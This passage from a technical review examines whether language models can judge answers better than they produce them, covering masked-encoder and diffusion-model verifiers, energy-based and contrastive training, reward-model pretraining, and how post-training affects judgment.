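The argument concerns only which tokens a model has to predict, not the direction of attention. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a model to predict both the next token and the one after it. After fine-tuning, its average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, was 76.0, compared with 74.1 for next-token training alone. The loss may therefore have some effect of its own, though Artetxe and colleagues found almost none when their models chose a missing word.

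This explanation applies much better to topics than to correctness. Zhang and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ is negligible, which means each token must indicate the class of its text. Words like "goal" and "referee" indicate a text about sport, but most words in a wrong solution would fit just as well in a correct one. When judging correctness, $\alpha$ would therefore be large, and the bound would guarantee very little even if the contexts were well connected.

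The paper also explains why masked models write poorly. They usually train with a fixed share of the tokens hidden, but a writer starts with almost none of the text visible and ends with almost all of it. Varying the hidden share between 15% and 30%, instead of fixing it at 30%, lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts new text, from 50.2 to 45.1. Diffusion language models vary the share from 0% to 100%.

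### Masked encoders as reward models

The experiments so far used tasks that only resemble judging. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) fine-tuned masked encoders as reward models that choose the better of two responses. The prompt contains an instruction and both responses, then a sentence saying which response is better, with its number masked for the model to fill in. Pan first tried the usual method of adding a layer on the network's vectors, but it worked less well.

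The table gives percentage accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs where guessing scores 50%. The specialists are three models, one for each column.

| Model | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked specialists | 400 million | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 |
| One masked model for everything | 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM | 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 |

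On reasoning (maths and code), the small specialist matched a next-token reward model 175 times its size. It was 3.5 points behind on safety, where the better response is often a refusal, and 11 points behind on chat. Pan suggests that large models do better on chat because they have already trained on conversations. One pass of training on conversations raised the small model's chat score to 83.9%.

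The comparison favours the small models in two ways. Each specialist handles only one domain, and the single model trained for all three did much worse. The small models also receive both responses together, which the benchmark's official procedure for reward models does not allow. A model comparing two programs may identify the line where they differ, even if it couldn't determine whether either program works.

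Pan also didn't include a next-token model of the same size trained in the same way, so these results can't show that masked pretraining caused the good scores. Two-way attention is clearly not enough by itself, because an older reward model of the same size, whose backbone also has two-way attention, scored only 38.5% on reasoning. That backbone was trained in the style of ELECTRA, which learns to detect replaced words. Pan's results do show that a model can judge well without being able to write answers, at least when it is given two responses to compare. Pan measured judgment after fine-tuning and didn't test production.

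### Diffusion models as judges

A diffusion language model uses two-way attention but can also write answers, so it could take the same tests of judging and producing as a next-token model. Nie and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model of each kind on the same data, and these two would suit a direct comparison of judgment. The two studies below use larger released models instead.

Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, gave the diffusion model LLaDA real-world claims with evidence about them. Without fine-tuning for the task, the model had to call each claim true or false and write a short justification. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that were correct when the prompt asked for the verdict first and when it asked for the justification first.

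| Model | Verdict first | Justification first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (next-token) | 69.7 | 72.5 |
| LLaDA 8B (diffusion) | 86.2 | 89.0 |
| Qwen3-8B (next-token, with reasoning) | 89.5 | 88.0 |

LLaDA did much better than Llama, despite training on far less text. Devasier reports separate accuracies for supported and refuted claims in a later test, which imply that about 71% of the claims were false. A judge that rejected every claim would therefore have done about as well as Llama. Qwen3, another next-token model, matched LLaDA, so next-token training doesn't prevent good performance here. The models also differ in data, later training and use of reasoning, so we can't attribute LLaDA's lead over Llama to diffusion.

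The order of the output matters less in a diffusion model because it can fill in the end of a text before the beginning. LLaDA produced its verdict within the first few steps even when the prompt asked for the justification first. Devasier then blocked the verdict until part of the justification was complete. Accuracy was 86.6% when a quarter of the justification had to be complete, 79.2% when half did, and 71.9% when 90% did. The last figure is again close to the score for rejecting everything. The model often had the right verdict early and then changed it to fit mistakes in its own justification.

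Further tests support this explanation. LLaDA's verdicts were 97.1% accurate when it was given a correct justification written by a person, but 57.3% accurate when it was given one it had written itself after Devasier forced it into a wrong verdict. The model can judge a claim well from good reasoning, but its own reasoning often made its judgment worse. The justifications were limited to about 48 tokens, and the evidence was already in the prompt, so longer reasoning might still help on harder problems. Devasier did not measure how well the models produce facts.

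*Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures both producing and judging. It begins with small Sudoku puzzles and a version of LLaDA trained to solve them. A simple classifier on the network's internal vectors distinguished wrong digits from right ones with an AUROC of 0.838, compared with 0.685 for the model's confidence in each digit. The internal vectors therefore contained information about errors that the model's probabilities did not fully reflect, as other researchers have found in next-token models.

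Training a diffusion model to restore damaged text didn't teach it to reliably repair its own errors. In principle, the model can correct an error by hiding the wrong token and predicting it again. But when the researchers hid exactly the wrong digits in 77 failed puzzles, the model solved only 6 of them. The rest of the text still supported the original mistake, so the model usually made it again.

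Oh and colleagues then built a verifier called DiVR on the same network. They froze the generator's weights and added a small set of adjustments and an output layer, which together have about 1% as many parameters as the network. They trained the verifier on the model's own solutions to 2,000 GSM8K questions, four per question, labelled by whether the final answer was right. The table shows the percentage of the time different methods chose a correct answer from the same four samples. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target.

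| Way of choosing | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 68.7 | 24.6 | 33.7 |
| Highest average log-probability | 68.5 | 23.6 | 34.6 |
| Majority vote | 75.7 | 28.8 | 38.2 |
| DiVR | 82.2 | 34.2 | 49.2 |
| Perfect choice | 85.4 | 43.4 | 49.8 |

The first row is also the rate at which the model produces correct answers, so the table measures producing and judging on the same questions. Choosing by likelihood was no better than chance, much as Zenn and Geiping found for next-token models on most of their datasets. DiVR achieved 81% of the possible improvement over a random choice on GSM8K, 51% on MATH-500, and 96% on Countdown, where a proposed solution is easy to check. DiVR was not trained on Countdown or MATH-500.

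Asking for a written verdict also worked badly in another experiment on GSM8K, where the model wrote its solution in blocks and a score determined when to rewrite a block and which version to keep. Accuracy was 68.7% without rewriting and 67.9% when the score came from asking the model whether its partial solution was correct. It rose to 74.2% with a trained output layer on the unchanged network and 78.8% with DiVR. After pretraining, this version of LLaDA had trained only to solve such problems, which may have made its written verdicts worse. Even so, accuracy differed by more than 10 points depending on how the researchers read out a judgment from a model with the same pretrained weights.

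Oh and colleagues built the same verifier on Dream, the diffusion model that started from next-token weights, but not on a next-token model. Choosing among four samples with the verifier raised Dream's average accuracy on five maths and code benchmarks from 45.0%, for a single answer, to 59.0%. For the instruction-tuned LLaDA, which never had next-token pretraining, the average rose from 39.4% to 49.8%. The two generators differ in many other ways, but Dream's early next-token training did not prevent it from serving as the backbone of a useful verifier.

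## Contrastive and energy-based training

DiVR was trained to judge only after its network had been pretrained. Contrastive and energy-based objectives seem well suited to pretraining a judge because they train a scorer from the start, but what the scorer learns depends on its negative examples. In most large-scale pretraining, nobody has checked whether those examples are wrong.

### Learning a ratio from negatives

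Noise-contrastive estimation trains a classifier to tell real texts from texts that some noise source produced. Let $p_d$ be the distribution of real texts and $p_n$ that of the noise, and suppose the classifier sees equal numbers of each. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a text $y$ is real is

$$P(\text{real}\mid y)=\frac{p_d(y)}{p_d(y)+p_n(y)}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_d(y)}{p_n(y)}\right)$$

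The classifier computes a score $s(y)$ and outputs $\sigma(s(y))$. Its average loss is lowest when this output equals the true probability for every text, so the best possible score is

$$s^*(y)=\log\frac{p_d(y)}{p_n(y)}$$

A classifier trained only to separate data from noise learns the log ratio of their densities. If the noise source's probabilities are known, adding $\log p_n(y)$ to this ratio gives the log-probability of the text.

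Dai and Du derive two versions. In the binary version, the score is $-E(y)-c-\log p_n(y)$, where $c$ is an extra learned number. With enough data and a flexible enough energy, $c$ converges to $\log Z$, where $Z$ is the normaliser. The ranking version trains the model to pick the real text out of several, as in the contrastive loss given earlier. The normaliser cancels, so training doesn't recover it. This version suits questions and answers because every question has a different normaliser.

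Suppose people answer a question about Australia's capital with "Canberra" 50% of the time and "Sydney" 40% of the time, and the noise source gives these answers 25% and 20% of the time. Both answers are twice as common in the data as in the noise, so the classifier gives both a score of $\ln 2\approx0.69$, even though only "Canberra" is correct. Adding the log of the noise probability, $\log p_n$, to each score recovers 50% and 40%, which next-token training would also have learned. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the two kinds of training learn the same distribution, consistent with the equivalence that Blondel and colleagues proved.

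The negatives determine which distinctions the network learns. In the binary version, each noise sample affects the weights in proportion to the classifier's estimate of the probability that it is real. Once the classifier gives a jumble of random words a 0.1% chance of being real, that sample has almost no effect. A network trained against such jumbles can therefore stop improving once it has learned grammar. To learn to reject a proof with one wrong sign, it needs negatives that contain errors of that kind and positives without them.

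### Detecting replaced words

*ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong et al., 2020) uses plausible words as negatives. A small masked model fills in about 15% of the positions in a text, and a second network labels every word as original or replaced. If the small model restores the original word, the label is "original". After pretraining, developers discard the small model and fine-tune the second network.

ELECTRA scored 85.0 on the GLUE tasks, compared with 82.2 for BERT. The gain came mostly from learning at every position. When the loss covered only the 15% of positions the small model had filled in, ELECTRA scored 82.4. A masked model that restored the original word at every position scored 84.3, so detecting replacements instead of restoring words added only 0.7 points. Results were best when the small model had a quarter to half as many parameters as the detector. Larger small models produced harder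 negatives but made the results worse.

*Electric* (2020), by the same group, turned this into a proper energy-based model. It assigns an energy to every word in a text and trains with noise-contrastive estimation, so it can estimate the text's pseudo-log-likelihood in a single pass. Electric ranked candidate speech transcriptions better than next-token models did, and much faster than masked models did.

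It is still unclear whether training a model to detect replaced words works better than masked training. Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025), in *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, trained a newer masked model on the same French text as an older model that detects replaced words. The older model learned more from the same data and scored higher overall, while the newer one was faster. The architectures also differ, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. Detecting replaced words also doesn't reliably produce a good judge of answers, as Pan's comparison showed with a reward model built on an ELECTRA-style backbone.

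Some of these negatives are false statements, since a small model might well replace "Canberra" with "Sydney". But if the text wrongly said "Sydney" to begin with, that word counts as original, and a replacement that happens to correct it to "Canberra" counts as a negative.

### Machine-written text as negatives

A language model can also supply whole texts as negatives. If $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the noise distribution, the best score is $\log p_d(y)-\log p_{\text{LM}}(y)$, and multiplying the language model by the exponential of that score gives back the data distribution:

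$$p(y)=\frac{p_{\text{LM}}(y)\exp(-E(y))}{Z}$$

This is a residual energy-based model. The energy only has to describe what the language model gets wrong.

In *Real or Fake?* (2019), Bakhtin, Gross and colleagues trained energy-based scorers to distinguish human from machine text. The scorers still worked well when the test texts came from a generator with a different architecture, but they were more sensitive to changes in the generator's training text. Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) then used the energy scores to resample a language model's outputs, which lowered perplexity and produced texts that people rated higher.

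A score for human authorship can be a bad guide to correctness, because a correct solution in a typical machine style would get a low score and a person's mistake could get a high one. More recent work has mainly used residual energies to improve generation. For example, *Energy-Based Diffusion Language Models for Text Generation* (Xu, Geffner et al., 2025) adds a residual energy to a diffusion model, which otherwise fills in several words at a time as if they were independent.

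### Turning a discriminator into a better language model

If a discriminator can tell a language model's texts from real ones, it seems to have learned something that next-token training missed. Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022), in *Why GANs are overkill for NLP*, show that the same information can always improve the language model's likelihood. (GANs, or generative adversarial networks, train a generator to fool a discriminator.)

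Let $f(y)$, between 0 and 1, be the discriminator's suspicion that a text is fake. Its advantage $a$ is its average suspicion of the model's texts minus its average suspicion of the training texts. With an advantage of 0.2, it would be right 60% of the time on an even mix. Now make suspicious texts less likely:

$$q'(y)=\frac{q(y)\,e^{-af(y)}}{Z}$$

The average loss on the training texts falls by $-a\,\mathbb E_{\text{data}}[f]-\log Z$. Because $\log Z\le Z-1$ and $e^{-r}\le1-r+r^2/2$ for $r\ge0$, $\log Z$ is at most $-a\,\mathbb E_q[f]+a^2/2$. The loss therefore falls by at least

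$$a\big(\mathbb E_q[f]-\mathbb E_{\text{data}}[f]\big)-\frac{a^2}{2}=\frac{a^2}{2}$$

which is 0.02 nats per text in the example. The converse also holds. If another model has a lower loss, and its probabilities are never more than a factor $C$ from the first model's, then the two models' probabilities can be combined into a discriminator with an advantage of at least the difference in loss divided by $2\ln C$.

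The new model is again a residual energy-based model, and its normaliser $Z$ sums over every possible text. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues avoid this sum by having the discriminator compare the real next token with one that the model sampled after the same words, so the normaliser covers only the vocabulary. If the discriminator's average advantage is $b$ per token, the loss on a text of $N$ tokens falls by at least $Nb^2/2$. For 1,000 tokens and an advantage of 0.02, that is 0.2 nats. Repeating the correction eventually gives a model whose text the available discriminators can barely distinguish from the data.

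The two aims can differ when the model is much weaker than the discriminator. Suppose the model must describe people's ages as evenly spread from 0 to some maximum. To maximise likelihood, it must set the maximum to 119, the age of the oldest person when the paper appeared, because any lower maximum would give that person zero probability. But about 17% of its samples would be ages over 100, which are easy to recognise as fake. A lower maximum would give more realistic samples but an infinite loss.

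For language models, this result weakens the case for adding a discriminator to pretraining, since a larger next-token model could learn the same thing. Some of the case remains, because a discriminator of whole texts can use context in both directions, and the limits proved by Lin and colleagues mean that a compact next-token model may be unable to represent the corrected distribution. Still, the goal of both methods is to match the training text, including its common errors.

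### Matching captions to images

The best-known contrastive model, CLIP, learns to match images with captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it in 2021 on 400 million pairs from the internet. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so every image had 32,767 other captions as negatives. By the derivation above, the best score for an image $v$ and caption $t$ is

$$s^*(v,t)=\log\frac{p(t\mid v)}{p(t)}+\text{a constant for each image}$$

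The researchers who built CLIP first trained a model to write image captions. It learned to recognise ImageNet objects, without training on that dataset's labels, about three times more slowly than a model that predicted which words a caption contained, regardless of order. Switching from word prediction to the contrastive loss made learning another four times faster. This is one of the clearest cases where training a scorer took less computation than training a generator.

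A contrastively trained network can find the right caption without attending to word order, because a batch might contain a caption about a horse eating grass but will almost never contain the same caption with "horse" and "grass" swapped. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) showed that CLIP and similar models often fail to prefer a correct caption over one with the same words rearranged. Adding rearranged captions as negatives during training improved results on their tests. But *SugarCrepe* (2023), a benchmark with more natural wrong captions, showed that such methods had improved the models much less than earlier tests suggested.

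A captioning model predicts words in order, so its likelihood should be more sensitive to their rearrangement. It is nearly perfect on some benchmarks, but *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that a language model without access to the image can also do very well on some of them. For example, "The grass is eating the horse" is an unlikely sentence whatever the picture shows. The paper corrects for this by dividing $p(t\mid v)$ by some power of $p(t)$. With a power of 1, this gives the ratio that CLIP's score estimates. It is also the baseline correction of Holtzman and colleagues, with the image in place of the question.

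*Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) compared captioning with contrastive training more fairly by matching data, computation and model size. The image networks trained by captioning were competitive at classification and better on tasks that combine images with language. CLIP's early advantage therefore doesn't show that contrastive training generally learns better features.

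By 2025, developers were using both contrastive and captioning losses. SigLIP 2, a family of image models from Google, combines the two with other losses. OpenVision 2 dropped its predecessor's contrastive loss and kept only captioning. It took less time to train and performed about as well inside chat models that read images. Those tests mostly measure how useful the image network is to a language model, rather than how well the trained model scores a given caption.

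### Energy-Based Transformers

Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, argue that a model should generate by learning to verify. They cite the generative AI paradox of West and colleagues as a problem that this would help to solve. Their network takes the text so far, $x$, and a guess about the next token, $\hat y$, and returns one number, the energy $E_\theta(x,\hat y)$. The guess starts as random noise and is a whole distribution over the vocabulary. The model improves it by gradient descent:

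$$\hat y_{k+1}=\hat y_k-\alpha\,\nabla_{\hat y}E_\theta(x,\hat y_k)$$

Each descent step changes the guess and leaves the weights fixed. Training runs two or three of these steps, compares the final guess with the real next token using the ordinary next-token loss, and adjusts the weights so that descent ends closer to the right answer. This requires differentiating through the descent steps.

An Energy-Based Transformer trains without negative examples, so its loss is still that of a next-token model. It differs from a standard transformer in how it computes the prediction. Gladstone and colleagues avoid contrastive training because the number of wrong outputs whose energy must be raised grows exponentially with the dimension of the output. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) has since reported a contrastively trained energy model that generates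 detailed 256-by-256-pixel images, so the obstacle may be less serious than it seemed, at least for images.

In the main result, its loss fell up to 35% more steeply than a standard transformer's as training was scaled up in quantities such as the amount of data. The largest models had about 800 million parameters. The table compares the perplexity (lower is better) of two small models with the same training set-up.

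| Model | Pretraining text | GSM8K | SQuAD (reading) | Elementary maths | Matching brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 31.4 | 49.6 | 52.3 | 79.8 | 131.5 |
| Energy-Based Transformer | 33.4 | 43.3 | 53.1 | 72.6 | 125.3 |

The energy-based model was worse on text like its training data but better on three of the four other datasets. These figures don't measure whether a model answers correctly or can tell right answers from wrong ones.

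The models in the table also used very different amounts of computation. Training a standard transformer takes about $6N$ operations per token, where $N$ is the number of parameters. One step of descent takes about $10N$ because it requires an extra derivative, and the input is twice as long because it holds both the text and the guesses. Two steps therefore take about $40N$, or 6.7 times as much as a standard transformer. *Transformers Energized*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the energy-based models needed about ten times the computation to reach equal perplexity, but that their perplexity improved 3% faster with each added unit of computation. If both trends continued, each tenfold increase in computation would close only about 3% of that tenfold gap, so catching up would take more than 30 such increases. These models are more promising when data is scarce, because they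 seem to gain more from additional text.

The energy-based model lowered its perplexity by up to 29% on unfamiliar datasets by taking extra refinement steps at test time and choosing the lowest-energy guess from several. A standard transformer can't refine a single token this way, so it gained nothing. It could in principle reason in words instead, but the models in this test were too small to benefit.

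Choosing the guess with the lowest energy is the closest of these tests to judging. On the bracket-matching data, choosing from five guesses lowered perplexity by 4% to 8% early in training and by 10% to 14% later. Gladstone and colleagues did not see the improvement grow with training on the other benchmarks. Early in training, choosing from ten guesses was sometimes worse than choosing from two, probably because a larger set is more likely to contain a bad guess with a misleadingly low energy.

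In *Energy-guided Recursive Model*, Zhao and Tang (2026) tested the energy on ordinary web text. They trained a 45-million-parameter Energy-Based Transformer and generated eight guesses for each prediction.

| Method | Perplexity | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| First guess | 44.189 | – |
| Lowest energy | 44.180 | 0.02% |
| Average of all eight | 44.147 | 0.09% |

The learned energy was barely better than taking the first guess and worse than simple averaging. This doesn't contradict the original results, which showed the largest gains on unfamiliar data, but it only weakly supports calling the energy a verifier.

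Energies can select very well when people write the rules into them. Zhao and Tang built energies from the rules of Sudoku, mazes and other puzzles and used them to choose from 128 candidate solutions. The choice was correct every time the candidates included a correct solution. On mazes, this gave 99.3% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for choosing the candidate in which the network was most confident. This advantage, which Lean also has as a proof checker, does not come from the network's pretraining. In a side experiment on Sudoku, a learned energy and the network's confidence each chose a correct solution to 1,574 of 2,048 puzzles.

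A more basic reason to doubt that the energy measures correctness is that it scores a guess about one token. Gladstone and colleagues report low energies for predictable words such as "the" and high ones for surprising words such as "fox", so the energy seems to track how predictable the text is, much as an ordinary model's probabilities do. Their evidence for better understanding comes from images. A simple classifier on the network's vectors recognised 5.3% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 0.3% for a diffusion model. Both figures are very low, and the test did not involve judging an output.

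The blogger Rudraraju (2026) reports in *Energy-Based Transformers* finding no independent replication of the scaling result by May 2026. Pu, Lu and colleagues (2026) have since trained a related design at a slightly larger size in *OpenEBFM*, with up to 1.03 billion parameters. Their models take one step of gradient descent before predicting each token. When trained on one of three text collections, their largest model averaged 44.7% on 19 question-answering tasks, compared with 39.8% for a standard model of the same depth. Both models saw the same number of tokens, but Pu and colleagues didn't compare them at equal computation. The energy in this design scores a hidden vector instead of a candidate answer, so it can't be used directly to judge answers.

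*NRGPT* (2025) presents an alternative energy-based design that treats the layers of a transformer as movement across an energy landscape. It proves that this movement is gradient descent under certain conditions, but the versions that meet those conditions don't necessarily perform best. Descending a learned energy may therefore be a useful description of prediction but not the best method for it.

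### Pretraining a reward model

Contrastive pretraining has targeted evaluation most directly in reward models. Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced preference-model pretraining in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They took language models pretrained on next-token prediction, trained them to rank pairs of texts from the internet, and then trained them on a smaller set of human preferences. The pairs came from votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit and from Wikipedia edits that other editors had reverted. This intermediate stage reduced the number of human preferences the models needed.

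These negatives are much better suited to training a judge than random captions or machine-written text, because people had evaluated them. But votes reflect popularity as well as correctness, and a reverted edit may be vandalism that is easy to spot. *WorldPM* (2025) applied a similar method on a much larger scale, training models with up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million preferences from public forums. Larger models were better at judging objective knowledge and detecting deliberately misleading answers, but performance on subjective preferences showed no clear trend with size.

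Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, removed human judgments from the pretraining stage altogether. Their method, POLAR, collects answers to the same prompts from many language models, which they call policies. Given a prompt $x$, two answers $a_1$ and $a_2$ from one model and an answer $b$ from another, the reward model $r$ learns to score the matching pair higher:

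$$\mathcal L_{\text{POLAR}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,a_1,a_2)-r(x,a_1,b)\big)$$

This is the ranking version of noise-contrastive estimation with a single negative. The best score for an answer is therefore, up to a constant, the log of the ratio between the probability that the model that wrote $a_1$ would write it and the probability that another model would.

Correctness helps with this task only when the models differ in ability. Suppose one model answers a question correctly 90% of the time and another 30% of the time. Two answers from the first model are both right or both wrong 82% of the time, compared with 34% for one answer from each model, so correctness is a useful clue. If both models are right 60% of the time, the rate is 52% whether the answers come from the same model or different ones. The reward model would then have to rely on other features, such as wording, layout or the particular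 mistakes each model makes.

A second stage makes the score depend on quality. People rank three answers from one model, the best becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best as closer to the reference than the worst. Users of the finished model supply a good reference answer, and the score measures how closely a new answer resembles it in the ways this training emphasized.

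In the reported results, the 7-billion-parameter version picked the preferred answer in 81.0% of comparisons on science and technical subjects, while the baseline reward model managed 54.8%. On creative writing, the figures were 85.5% and 57.9%. Across all the preference tests, the 7-billion-parameter version beat the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM by an average of 5.8 points. Training with its scores raised the average of Llama 3.1 8B on 20 benchmarks from 47.4% to 56.3%, and that of Qwen2.5 32B from 64.5% to 70.5%. Performance also improved smoothly with more pretraining computation.

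It is less clear how much of this came from learning to tell models apart. Conventional reward models receive only the prompt and the answer, while POLAR also receives a reference, and comparing a solution with a good one is much easier than checking it alone. A fair test of this pretraining would give a second network the same references and ranked answers but skip the pretraining stage. The comparison with WorldPM doesn't isolate its effect, because the two models also differ in size, data and access to a reference. Needing a reference also limits the method's use, because nobody may have a good answer to the hardest questions.

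## How training after pretraining changes judgment

Developers rarely use a pretrained model as a judge without training it further. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. Then they train it on people's preferences between answers, or reward it for answers that a program can check. These later stages may cause poor judgment in the finished model, but they may also repair a weakness left by pretraining.

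### Training to solve and training to verify

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* compares two kinds of further training on maths problems. The researchers started with instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models and trained two copies of each for 1,000 steps with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a higher reward than other outputs for the same prompt. One copy earned rewards for solving problems. The other also wrote solutions, but earned rewards only for judging whether they were right. The researchers discarded problems on which all of the second copy's solutions were wrong.

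In the table, "solving" is the average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, and "verifying" is the share of correct verdicts on another model's solutions. All figures are percentages.

| Parameters | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to verify | Verifying, before | Verifying, after training to solve | Verifying, after training to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
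| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

The researchers conclude that learning to verify improves solving, but learning to solve doesn't improve verifying. The second claim holds for the two smaller models, but training to solve raised the largest model's verification accuracy by 4.4 points, almost as much as training to verify did. These are plain accuracies, so they could shift just because a model became more or less lenient.

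The second half needs a comparison with the models before training, which the solving columns lack. The paper gives one for the smallest model, using majority votes on four benchmarks. Accuracy averaged about 23% before training, 23% after training to solve and 25% after training to verify. Training to solve therefore barely changed this model's accuracy, so training to verify could easily match it. The largest model learned something different from each kind of training. Its solutions were about a quarter as long after training to verify as after training to solve, and it did better on MATH-500 (74.7% against 70.9%) but worse on the harder AIME 2025 problems (11.7% against 18.1%).

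Training a model to verify solutions may help it solve problems, because a model that reasons before its verdict can solve the problem again and compare the answers. Rewarding correct verdicts then partly rewards correct solving. The model trained to verify was also better at recovering from errors the researchers planted in half-finished solutions. At every model size, alternating between the two kinds of training raised the average solving score by 0.9 to 2.5 points over training only to solve, but it took extra computation.

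Judging can improve without any such transfer. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), a model learned to recognise routes that visit every point of a network exactly once, but couldn't produce any. It scored routes using probabilities, without writing out any reasoning in which it could have practised finding them.

### Judging and solving with images

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, ran a similar comparison on Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images. They trained one copy to choose the better response in each of 40,000 pairs, with a small extra reward for thinking before answering in a set format. They trained other copies to solve 70,000 problems, or on both sets of data. The table gives average scores on nine image-reasoning benchmarks and two benchmarks for judging responses.

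| Further training | Solving | Judging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 62.0 |
| Format only | 43.9 | 62.6 |
| Judging | 45.8 | 68.1 |
| Solving | 46.9 | 57.2 |
| Both, mixed | 45.1 | 64.9 |
| Judging, then solving | 46.7 | 62.9 |
| Solving, then judging | 47.7 | 64.9 |

Training models to judge again improved their solving, but here training them to solve made their judging worse. Three other models trained to solve scored 32.3, 53.9 and 59.8 at judging. The lowest score is well below what guessing between two responses would give, so that model probably often failed to give a usable verdict. Some of the decline may therefore come from following the judging prompt less well rather than from worse judgment.

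Part of the improvement in solving didn't come from learning to judge. The untrained model scored 42.1 when it wasn't asked to think first, and training to judge added 3.7 points in total. Asking the model to think and rewarding only the format gave 1.8 of those points. On tests of image perception, however, training to judge helped, while the format alone didn't. Wang and colleagues suggest that checking responses against images improved the model's perception.

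Improving a model's judgment doesn't always improve its answers. *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) trained one model to write responses and judge them, and its responses improved less in the setting where its judgments improved more.

Two other methods improve solving, but they provide more than practice at giving verdicts. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) trained models to write critiques of flawed solutions and got better results than training them to imitate correct ones. GPT-4o wrote the training critiques, so the models also learned from a stronger model's explanations. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a model revised its solutions using feedback from a fixed verifier and earned a reward if the final version was right. Its first attempts, before any feedback, improved by about 30% in relative terms, but the model itself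 was never trained to judge.

### Judging its own answers and other models' answers

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared base and further-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. They measured how much accuracy rises when only the answers a judge accepts are counted, which is essentially the gap that Song and colleagues measured. Further training made the models much better at solving problems. They also accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less accuracy from judging their own work, but they became more useful as judges of answers from other model families.

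The models could gain less from their own verdicts without having become worse judges, because stronger models make fewer errors and, as Song and colleagues found, their errors are harder to detect. Some models also check their work before they answer. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs, compared with 1% to 2% of Qwen2.5's. The results on other families' answers are more informative, because the models judged the same answers before and after training. These results are consistent with the improvement in the 7-billion-parameter maths model, though some of the improvement may come from better instruction-following, since base models often follow instructions poorly.

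### A judge's taste for predictable writing

Further training could also give a judge the same preferences it gives a writer. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* on OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two families of 7-billion-parameter models with public versions from each training stage. After SFT, both families went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on ranked pairs of answers. OLMo-2 then had a final stage that included reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

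Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers measured each story's surprise as its average negative log-probability per token under the other family's base model. Compared with the base models' stories, the trained OLMo-2 versions' stories were 7.0% to 9.2% less surprising, and the trained Zephyr versions' were 24% to 25% less surprising. Almost all of the drop came with SFT.

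Every version then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Base models can't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token after a prompt asking which story was better. They averaged over both display orders and fitted

$$p_x=a+b\,(\text{difference in surprise})+c\,(\text{difference in log length})$$

where $p_x$ is the probability of choosing story $x$. Here each story's surprise comes from its own family's base model, not the other family's. A negative $b$ means the judge prefers the more predictable story.

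| Stage | $b$ for OLMo-2 | $b$ for Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.057 | +0.024 |
| SFT | −0.048 | +0.023 |
| DPO | −0.064 | +0.076 |
| Final | −0.069 | (same as DPO) |

For OLMo-2's judges, the two stories in an average pair differed in surprise by 0.40 nats per token, so the change from −0.057 to −0.069 shifts the choice by only about half a percentage point. The true shift could be larger, because there were only ten prompts. When surprise was measured with the other family's base model, the upper 95% bound on the shift was 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 for the pairs that differ most. By the same measure, OLMo-2's base model already leaned about 2.6 points towards the predictable story, so the data can't rule out that training doubled this preference.

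The pairs also mixed stories from different training stages, so predictability was hard to separate from quality. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make pairs that differed only in predictability, but the methods that made stories less predictable also made some incoherent. The study doesn't test whether judges favour stories from their own model family, because no judge was given any.

Further training did make the models' verdicts on creativity worse. When asked which story was "more creative", the base models chose an intact story over the same words in random order 95% (OLMo-2) and 88% (Zephyr) of the time. After SFT, the figures were 47% and 13%. When asked which was "better", every version chose the intact story at least 88% of the time, so the trained models could still recognise a coherent story even when their verdicts on creativity didn't show it. The order in which the two stories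 appeared also affected the "more creative" verdicts more after training than before.

### Calibration before and after preference training

The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, sorts $N$ answers into bands $B_m$ by confidence and averages the mismatch between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m)-\text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

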